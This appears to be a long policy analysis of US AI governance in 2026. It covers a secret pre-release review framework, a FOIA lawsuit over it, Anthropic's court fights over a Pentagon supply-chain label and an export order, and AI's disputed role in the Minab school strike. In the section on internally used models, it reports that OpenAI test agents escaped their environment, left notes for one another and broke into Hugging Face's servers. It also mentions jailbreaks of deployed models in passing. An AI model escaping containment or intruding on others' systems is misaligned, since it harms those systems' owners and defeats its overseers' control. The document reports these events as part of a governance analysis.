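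The June 26 exception was for US organisations, so allied governments and foreign companies had to wait. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Their position was no clearer in August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a "quiet relocation of the question of who may access these models" away from open politics. The problem for allies is partly practical. Their hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and their security agencies cannot plan repairs around early access if they don't know whether they will get a model before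 the public does.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, ten days before the action against Anthropic, President Trump had signed the order meant to govern these decisions. The order is public and appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models and a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models" before release. The classified process would set the threshold at which a model becomes covered.

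Under the framework, a developer would first ask the government whether a model under development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and selected trusted partners could also have the model before the public did. The framework would set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property for the period of government access. The director of the NSA would decide whether a model was covered, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

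The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House went further in a social media post reported by PBS, saying "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order described the choice of models too vaguely.

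It is hard to know how voluntary the review is in practice. A developer that declines breaks no rule, but in June one official complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, and the government then used export controls against the company. The alleged jailbreak gave officials a separate reason for the controls, so the episode does not prove that they punish developers who decline review, but a developer deciding whether to submit its next model would surely consider it.

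The order classifies the measuring process and the threshold, though officials may share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It neither classifies the voluntary framework nor requires anyone to publish it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. Most of the later argument has been about the lack of a publication requirement.

### The framework of August 2026

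On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not describe its contents. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the official said. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

The next day White House staff went through the framework with a larger group. Forlini names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with some smaller companies. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when the discussion turned to the framework itself. Companies that were not invited had to rely on the press for information.

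Reporters learned most of what they know from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. The government would keep each model in a high-security environment during the review and log in detail who used it. Several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

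The framework does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", according to Axios and Nolan's source. This may be partly deliberate, since the exact threshold is part of the classified measuring process. But it means a company can find out whether its model is covered only by asking the officials who will review it. A small developer would struggle to judge in advance whether to set aside a month before launch.

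Open models, which anyone can download and run, are outside the framework. Axios reports that the text expressly disclaims any restriction on them after release. This leaves out the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American review would have had little influence over those companies anyway. American developers of open models avoid a delay before launch, but some told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

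### Models used only inside companies

A review that starts shortly before release misses what a company does with a model earlier, as well as any model the company never releases. This was already a concern when the framework appeared, because in July OpenAI models in internal testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour back to early May, when AI agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. Protect Democracy's complaint cites a later outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

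One reported term might narrow this gap by limiting internal use. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, and Nolan took this to mean that the developer's staff would lose some access while the government tested the model. But the sentence could equally refer to government employees, since the order told agencies to write insider-threat rules for the period when the government holds a model. Publishing the relevant paragraph would show which reading is right.

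Even on Nolan's reading, the limit would last only a month and apply only to models that a company had chosen to submit. The order was designed to give defenders a head start before attackers could use a new model, not to supervise laboratories, and a review just before release suits that purpose fairly well. It becomes a problem if people assume that the framework also covers the risks of internal use, which they cannot check while the text is secret.

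### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, which litigates against what it sees as authoritarian uses of government power, tried to get the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). This law lets anyone request federal records but allows agencies to withhold those covered by listed exemptions. On August 7 the group sent nearly identical requests to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and BIS, the export control office that had handled the Anthropic order. Besides the text, it requested the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE, the names of the participants in each, and the terms they had accepted. It asked the agencies to respond quickly.

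ONCD answered on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal of faster handling and appealed the next day. BIS and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline for answering requests for faster handling. The science office asked the group to send its request another way, and the group resent it on August 25.

The group sued all four on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington, DC. It asked the judge to make them finish searching by September 15 and, by September 30, either release the records or justify withholding them. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that a later victory would be much less useful. GOLD EAGLE relied on a law protecting companies that share cybersecurity information, which was due to expire on September 30 unless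 Congress extended it. California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Meanwhile, new models were going through the review. This last argument is the most persuasive because it didn't depend on what Congress or California did.

*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI lawsuits, reports that the two sides agreed in a joint filing on September 15 to narrow the request from six categories of records to four. The four categories were the framework's text, the terms for AI companies joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of legal authority. The criteria for choosing partners, which the complaint had sought, had no category of their own. If officials recorded those criteria outside the framework, the narrower request may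 not cover them.

ONCD replied for all four agencies on October 30. It had found 30 records (60 pages) and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presented this as a refusal despite the September agreement. That describes the outcome fairly, but an agency that agrees to a narrower request does not normally give up its right to claim exemptions.

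The answer came 84 days after the request, which is quick by FOIA standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that a simple request to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days in the 2025 financial year. The lawsuit probably helped speed up the answer.

### The index of withheld records

ONCD sent a Vaughn index with its reply. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. Requesters can't easily argue that a record should be public without knowing what it is, so the agency has to list each item it is withholding, with the exemption and the reason. Protect Democracy had asked for such an index from the start in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), along with an estimate of how much of each document the agencies could not release.

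Protect Democracy has posted the letter and index online. The table compares the four categories with Bot Mutiny's description of what the index lists.

| What the group asked for | What the index lists | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | One seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Terms for joining GOLD EAGLE | No record described this way | None |
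| Documents identifying trusted partners | 28 records (46 pages) dated June 25 to September 17, 2026: emails and one Commerce letter to AI companies | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE | One seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 5 |

Forlini could not tell in August whether the framework was final or still in progress. The July 31 date in these descriptions supports the White House's statement that officials had finished it by the deadline.

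The emails show more about how the exceptions work. Officials identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government says it keeps the names secret because they derive from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. It seems that companies propose their own customers and officials clear some or all of them. Officials were identifying partners five weeks before they finished the framework and were still doing so in mid-September, so the practice did not end with the June emergency.

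The one Commerce letter may be Lutnick's letter of June 26, which falls within the dates and fits the description. If so, the government has withheld in full a letter that Semafor has already quoted at a length of several sentences. A leak does not by itself oblige an agency to release a record, but the government would find it hard to explain why it could not separate those sentences from the names in the annex.

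The missing GOLD EAGLE terms are puzzling because, according to the White House, the clearinghouse was already taking in vulnerabilities in July. Companies may have joined without written terms, another agency may hold the terms, or the search may have missed them.

### The exemptions

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. ONCD wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". In the case of the framework, this conflicts with the August 3 remarks of the official who answered a question about its contents by talking about unclassified things. Perhaps the official spoke loosely, or only some passages are classified. Officials may also have classified the document later, which the government's rules allow even after a FOIA request if a senior official directs it. All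 of these explanations are hard to reconcile with the August 4 meeting, when staff went through the framework with a room of company representatives. Protect Democracy's lawyers made the same point before the government had claimed the exemption.

Exemption 3 applies where another law requires secrecy. ONCD cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that give the government information about cyber threats. Congress wrote the law for information like the technical signature of an attack. A customer list is not obviously that kind of information, and rules the government wrote itself fit the law even less well.

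For the 28 partner records, the government also claims Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information obtained from a company. This looks like its best claim, because companies commonly keep customer lists private and a rival could use one to target OpenAI's or Anthropic's best clients. However, the exemption fits a list that a company submits better than the government's decision about that list. An email could show how many names officials cleared, and on what conditions, without identifying a customer.

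ONCD relies on Exemption 5's protections for communications with the president, discussions before a decision, and advice from lawyers. The draft order fits these protections well because it dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version and includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on what it may lawfully do. Officials would write less candidly if they expected such drafts to become public.

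Exemption 5 is a poor fit for the finished framework. Courts have generally refused to let agencies use the exemption's protection for internal discussions to hide rules they actually apply, and the government had shown this document to outsiders. The government might reply that the framework was still open to revision, as talk of "next steps" with industry suggests, but its own official had called the framework complete.

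The final order opens with the usual reference to the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws", which names no particular statute. When Protect Democracy asked for the programme's legal basis, the government referred to a draft that it would not release. The advice in the draft may deserve protection, but the government could publicly name the statute it relies on in one sentence.

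ONCD also claimed that it could not reasonably separate any releasable information from the rest. FOIA requires agencies to release what they can separate, so this claim has to hold for every page. That is hard to believe for the seven-page framework, because a published order already describes its main features, including the 30-day period and the role of trusted partners. The judge can read the records privately and decide. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

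### The case for secrecy and the case against

The government has stronger reasons to withhold some records than others. If it published a list of organisations with early access to a model that is good at hacking, a foreign intelligence service could try to reach the model through the least careful of them. The list would also show which power companies and banks did not have the model to check their own systems. The threshold for coverage is sensitive too, because it would indicate which capabilities worry the NSA and let a developer tune a model to score just below it.

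Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, warned against overregulation on October 1 and urged closer collaboration with industry, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026). If the framework is a voluntary understanding between the government and a few companies, there is another argument against publishing it, because nobody else has duties under it and those companies might share less if they expected publication. That argument is less convincing because the framework affects other businesses too. Its terms help determine when they can buy new models and which of their competitors get them first.

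Smaller developers complain that the framework favours large ones. The three leading laboratories commented on the draft, so they could object to terms that others have never seen. But the review mainly burdens those same laboratories, and Axios' sources expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. There is little evidence so far of a large advantage. Nolan reports that smaller companies are worried about the future, but not that they have lost customers.

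Favouritism is a more serious charge, with even less evidence to support it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has a history of playing companies off against one another and has retaliated against AI companies before. That is a reason to want oversight of the list, but it does not show that anyone was put on the list, or kept off it, as a favour. An honest official could not easily disprove the suspicion either, because the government is withholding the records that would do so.

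The broadest objection is to the secrecy itself, and it holds even if every official acted in good faith. People who disagree about how much to regulate AI have made it in similar terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a House Democrat who wants more federal oversight, argued that it belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". In September more than two dozen groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. R Street and Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants stricter regulation, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Without the framework's text, Congress cannot tell what it might need to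 change.

### What officials could publish

Much of the framework looks safe to release. Protect Democracy said in its complaint that it was seeking the procedures, terms and criteria for access, not classified material. Officials could publish the steps of the review, the agencies that take part, the rules for handling a developer's model, and whether company staff lose access during the 30 days. They could black out any passage that gives a threshold or describes a test, and an attacker would gain very little from the rest.

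The case for publishing the criteria for trusted partners is slightly weaker, since a company with hidden foreign ties could tailor its application to them. But criteria such as running critical infrastructure, having a competent security team and passing an ownership check are fairly predictable, and an applicant would still have to convince officials that it met them. Publishing the criteria would help a hospital network or a small security firm decide whether and how to apply.

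Publishing numbers would carry even less risk. The government could report how many organisations the companies had proposed, how many it had cleared and refused, and how many were in each sector or allied country, using ranges where a small figure would identify someone. It could also report how many models it had reviewed and how long each review took. The sector counts would have shown in June whether "critical infrastructure" meant mostly utilities and hospitals or mostly large technology companies. The index already gives counts and dates for the partner records without exposing any customer.

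The names should probably stay secret while early access lasts, and some of them for longer. Publishing them later would help in cases like GPT-5.6, where the partners' head start ended with the general release on July 9. Someone who learned the names in the autumn could no longer use them to reach an unreleased model, though OpenAI might still have commercial reasons to object. Mythos 5 is different because Anthropic never offered it to everyone, and a list of its users would remain useful to attackers.

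The criteria and numbers alone would not show whether a particular company was put on the list without meeting the criteria. Someone outside the agencies that made the list would have to check the names against the criteria, and could do so without publishing the names.

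## What courts could and could not settle

Judges are the obvious outsiders to check a disputed government decision because they can order officials to produce records, read secret ones in private and cancel a decision that has no legal basis. Anthropic went to court in March 2026, after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and has so far won one case and lost another. No judge ruled on the June export order before Lutnick withdrew it.

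### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two because it did not believe Claude was safe for either use.

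On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military cannot do without it.

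Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with the company.

Hegseth's formal determination followed on March 3 and relied on two laws. The first is a military procurement statute known as section 3252, and companies can challenge a label under it in an ordinary federal trial court. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under it. Anthropic therefore sued in both San Francisco and Washington on March 9. In both cases it argued that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety, denied it due process, and misused laws that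 Congress wrote to stop sabotage.

The government's main evidence was a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises his reasons. Besides the refusal itself, Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him worry that the company might make its software stop working. According to press reports that Anthropic put into the record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

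Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and said it had no "kill switch" for models the military already had. It also filed evidence that the label could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What came out in court

The San Francisco case produced facts and admissions that neither side had offered in public. The clearest example concerned Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of a July 30 hearing, Parloff (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, James Harlow, said Hegseth had no legal authority beyond the procurement steps listed in the statute. Contractors who had read only Hegseth's February announcement could not have known that.

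The dates of the documents also weakened the government's case. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, pointed out that work on Michael's memorandum, dated March 2, came after the announcements it was supposed to justify. Judge Rita Lin said she saw nothing in the record about a threat from Anthropic as of February 27, when Trump issued his directive. Harlow replied that she should judge Trump's post on its face.

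Mongan also accused the government of changing its reasons. He said the concern in the memorandum was that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery, and that officials turned to what the company might train into future versions only after it showed that it couldn't alter a delivered model. Harlow's version of the concern is still reasonable, because the Pentagon needs new models regularly, it cannot inspect them as it would a rifle, and a developer could add a restriction without mentioning it. Harlow gave the example of a guardrail that he said had blocked the Centers for Disease Control from using Claude for a permitted task. Lin answered that the agency had been using the commercial version. But much of Harlow's argument applies to every leading AI company, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon labelled only Anthropic.

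The record also came to include emails between Amodei and Michael from the weeks before the break. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that Lin said after the emails were released that the record had "gotten worse for the government".

Some important facts stayed secret in court. Harlow would not say what the Anthropic executive had asked about the military operation, because he considered it unsuitable for the public record. He also objected when Lin asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude since the label. Although the operation was central to the Pentagon's case, outsiders still cannot tell whether the executive made a threat, raised an ethical objection or asked whether Claude suited the task.

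### Two courts, two results

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it the notice that due process required. She also held that Hegseth had not followed the established process for the section 3252 label, which made the label "arbitrary and capricious". She cancelled the label, the ban on doing business with Anthropic, and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's directive. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against agencies that had done nothing or had acted only temporarily.

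MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026) quotes Lin as accepting that the government "is certainly owed deference on weighty issues of national security". But by August officials were discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive settings, which she found inconsistent with a "genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the government had acted from a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

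Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case, agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool.

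On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one, taking a view closer to Thayer's. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the "kill switch" argument by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber".

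Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the statute to cover deceptive acts of subversion, not an honest contractor enforcing its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for any vendor whose licence restricts how customers use its product.

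The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which defines supply-chain risk more narrowly. But the courts disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Both could be partly right, because Lin was also judging Trump's directive and Hegseth's business ban, which went far beyond ending a contract. She also considered evidence from outside the agency's record.

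The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. The D.C. Circuit held that the need for speed allowed the government to give that chance afterwards.

Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20, when he wrote. In San Francisco, the government's appeal against a preliminary injunction that Lin granted in March was still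 open in October.

### Why no court ruled on the June order

Lutnick's letter would have been harder to challenge than Hegseth's label. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law that normally lets people sue an agency for acting without good reasons. Lin had relied on the APA when she called Hegseth's label arbitrary. Without the APA, Anthropic could not simply have asked a judge to decide whether Lutnick had enough evidence.

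It could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution or fell entirely outside the export law. An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, explains how courts can still hear such claims under section 3252, which also limits judicial review. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case brought by a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that constitutional claims can proceed unless Congress has clearly ruled them out. The same reasoning probably applies to the export law.

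Courts rarely accept the claim that an agency has acted entirely outside its statute. In 2025, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass". In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese textile company during its lawsuit. The company had to show that the Commerce Department had clearly violated the export law, not just plausibly argue that the department had misread it.

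Judges would also have been wary of overruling officials during an apparent emergency. In April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's label, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", Anthropic, against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. In June, officials were saying they needed time to harden national security systems, and a judge might well have given them a few weeks.

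The order lasted only a few weeks. Lin worked quickly in March, granting the preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, but she delayed its effect for a week so that the government could appeal. If Anthropic had sued on June 12 and another judge had followed the same timetable, the injunction would have taken effect on July 6, five days after Fable came back. Once Lutnick withdrew the controls, the government could have argued that there was nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and always end too soon for review, but Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge that this dispute qualified.

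The company also had reasons not to sue. Lutnick could end the order or grant exceptions whenever he liked, and Anthropic's staff were negotiating with his department within three days. How much this influenced the company is not publicly known. Anthropic was willing to sue the government, since it had asked Lin for final judgment in the Pentagon case two days before Lutnick's letter arrived. But the Pentagon had already cut it off, whereas Commerce could still ease its order. Even in the Pentagon case, the company was careful. When Lin asked at the July hearing about agencies' use of Claude, Mongan said that a strong relationship with the government was important to Anthropic and suggested discussing the matter privately.

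Anthropic could in theory have ignored the letter and challenged it later as a defence against penalties. But the export law allows prison sentences of up to 20 years, so it is hard to imagine its executives doing so.

### The arguments that remained open

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending laws on the transfer of technology to the mere use of a model. Anthropic's most natural argument would have been that using a model is not an export, and Commerce's advisory opinions on cloud software support that argument. In an ordinary APA case, a judge would decide which reading of the law was best, and Anthropic would have had a good chance of winning. But a better reading would not have been enough to show that Lutnick had clearly violated the law. Commerce could have replied that the old opinions concerned ordinary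 software and did not bind it when it imposed a new control.

The order's worldwide scope looks more vulnerable, because the military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited covers only a short list of countries. The government might have answered that anyone could give users in those countries access to a model running on the internet. It could also have relied on Lutnick's broader power over emerging technologies.

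A retaliation claim would have avoided these questions. Just Security noted in June that some suspected the government of targeting Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Lin's later findings about that dispute and the government's milder treatment of OpenAI after British testers broke GPT-5.5's safeguards would have helped the claim. But the export order came from a different department and followed a specific warning from Amazon. A judge who reasoned as Katsas did could have concluded that Lutnick acted because Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable, not because of anything it had said. The outcome would probably have depended on officials' messages from that week, which nobody outside the government has seen.

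### What *Ralls v. CFIUS* would have given Anthropic

The best precedent for obtaining the government's evidence is a case about wind farms. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in and around Navy training airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Neither told Ralls what evidence they had relied on.

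Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the bar did not clearly cover a complaint about procedure. Because Ralls owned the wind farm projects, due process required the government to tell the company about the decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before taking the projects away. Henderson, who dissented in the Anthropic case twelve years later, wrote the opinion. The parties settled in 2015, and no court decided whether the wind farms had endangered the Navy.

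Anthropic could have used *Ralls* to ask for the unclassified evidence behind Lutnick's letter. It soon had Amazon's report anyway, so the benefit would have been learning what else Commerce had, such as notes of Jassy's call, the other companies' complaints or any CAISI test results. If Commerce had nothing else, Anthropic would have learned that the government had relied only on a report that Anthropic could answer point by point.

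The government could reasonably have objected that Ralls lost property it had already bought, while Anthropic lost permission to supply foreigners. Courts have generally not treated exporting as a right. Anthropic could have answered that it also lost the use of its own product with American customers, as officials had intended.

Even if Anthropic had won that argument, *Ralls* would not have covered the NSA's classified assessments or any intelligence about a China-linked group. *Ralls* also entitles only the affected company to evidence, so customers and independent researchers would have learned only what Anthropic chose to pass on. The evidence would probably have come too late to help, too. In the Pentagon case, the government sent Anthropic its supporting materials 16 days after Hegseth's determination, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this. With the same delay in June, Anthropic would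 have received the evidence two days before the controls ended.

### Courts and the five tests

Independence is the easiest of the five tests for courts to pass, because neither side can remove a federal judge for ruling against it. Some people will still see the rulings as political, since President Biden appointed Lin and, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes, Trump appointed both Katsas and Rao. But Henderson, who would have ruled for Anthropic, is also a Republican appointee.

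Courts do less well on access to evidence. Judges can compel evidence only as far as the legal claim requires. A judge considering the June order, for example, would have had little reason to order new tests of what Amazon's technique could do. Few judges outside specialised bodies such as the surveillance court routinely handle classified files.

Courts are weakest on technical competence. At the argument in May, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", and both she and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability helped to justify the Pentagon's concern. That reasoning may be sensible for reviewing a procurement decision, but in a dispute about a jailbreak it would make the government's case stronger the less the judge understood the model.

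Courts publish detailed reasons, and the San Francisco and Washington opinions contain far more about the Pentagon dispute than anyone has published about the June order. But the opinions mostly address whether officials acted lawfully, which people easily mistake for a finding about the facts. After the September ruling, Hegseth posted "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion under a broad legal definition. It did not find that Anthropic would ever disable Claude during an operation, and it expressed no doubt about the company's good intentions.

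No fixed deadline applied in either case. Lin took 171 days from filing to final judgment and the D.C. Circuit took 200, both fast for litigation of this size. The emergency rulings came after 17 and 30 days, but at that stage judges mainly estimate who is likely to win and who would suffer more from waiting. The two emergency rulings also reached opposite results.

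## The Minab school strike and the disputed role of AI

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Hegseth announced his supply-chain label against Anthropic. That morning a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN story published by KSL. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) puts the number of children killed at 123.

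President Trump told reporters on March 7 that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day, according to ProPublica, Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public images and data, said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, striking next to the school. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Trump later said he would accept the investigation's results, according to Hürriyet Daily News. There is now little doubt that the United States fired the missile, although in September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. It is still unclear why the missile hit a school and whether AI contributed to the mistake.

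### What Maven does

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to find possible targets in satellite images, video and radar. The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines those detections with other intelligence. Military staff can use it to plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The system can suggest and rank targets and recommend munitions. It also uses language models such as Claude to scan and summarise documents. The military used Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, in Project Maven against Iran too, according to a government legal brief cited in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

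US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Senior US officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). That makes it likely that the Minab target passed through Maven at some point, but it doesn't show that Maven proposed the target.

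### What officials have told reporters

Most accounts of the strike begin with old intelligence. The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Two sources briefed on the early findings told CNN that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, built the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Albergotti reports that more recent satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that the school even appeared in Iranian business listings.

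In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that an analyst had raised concerns about the site as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating it as a target. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times story, describes a missed note and systems that did not exchange information. It matters whether officials read the warning and dismissed it, which would be bad judgement, or never received it because the database was badly designed.

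According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform also contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them. KEYT reported that two of the sources said senior commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. It isn't clear whether this platform was part of Maven.

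The claim about AI is the vaguest. Outlook India reports that Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed to the strike. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that also blamed a rushed process and drastic cuts to the teams that protect civilians. Neither account explains what people had relied on AI to do.

Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, rejected the idea that AI was to blame. They said the compound had probably come from a list people had compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. This is plausible, but much of it describes how the military usually works. The sources did not know, for example, whether anyone had asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images of the site.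 They also spoke in March, months before the later reports about the investigation.

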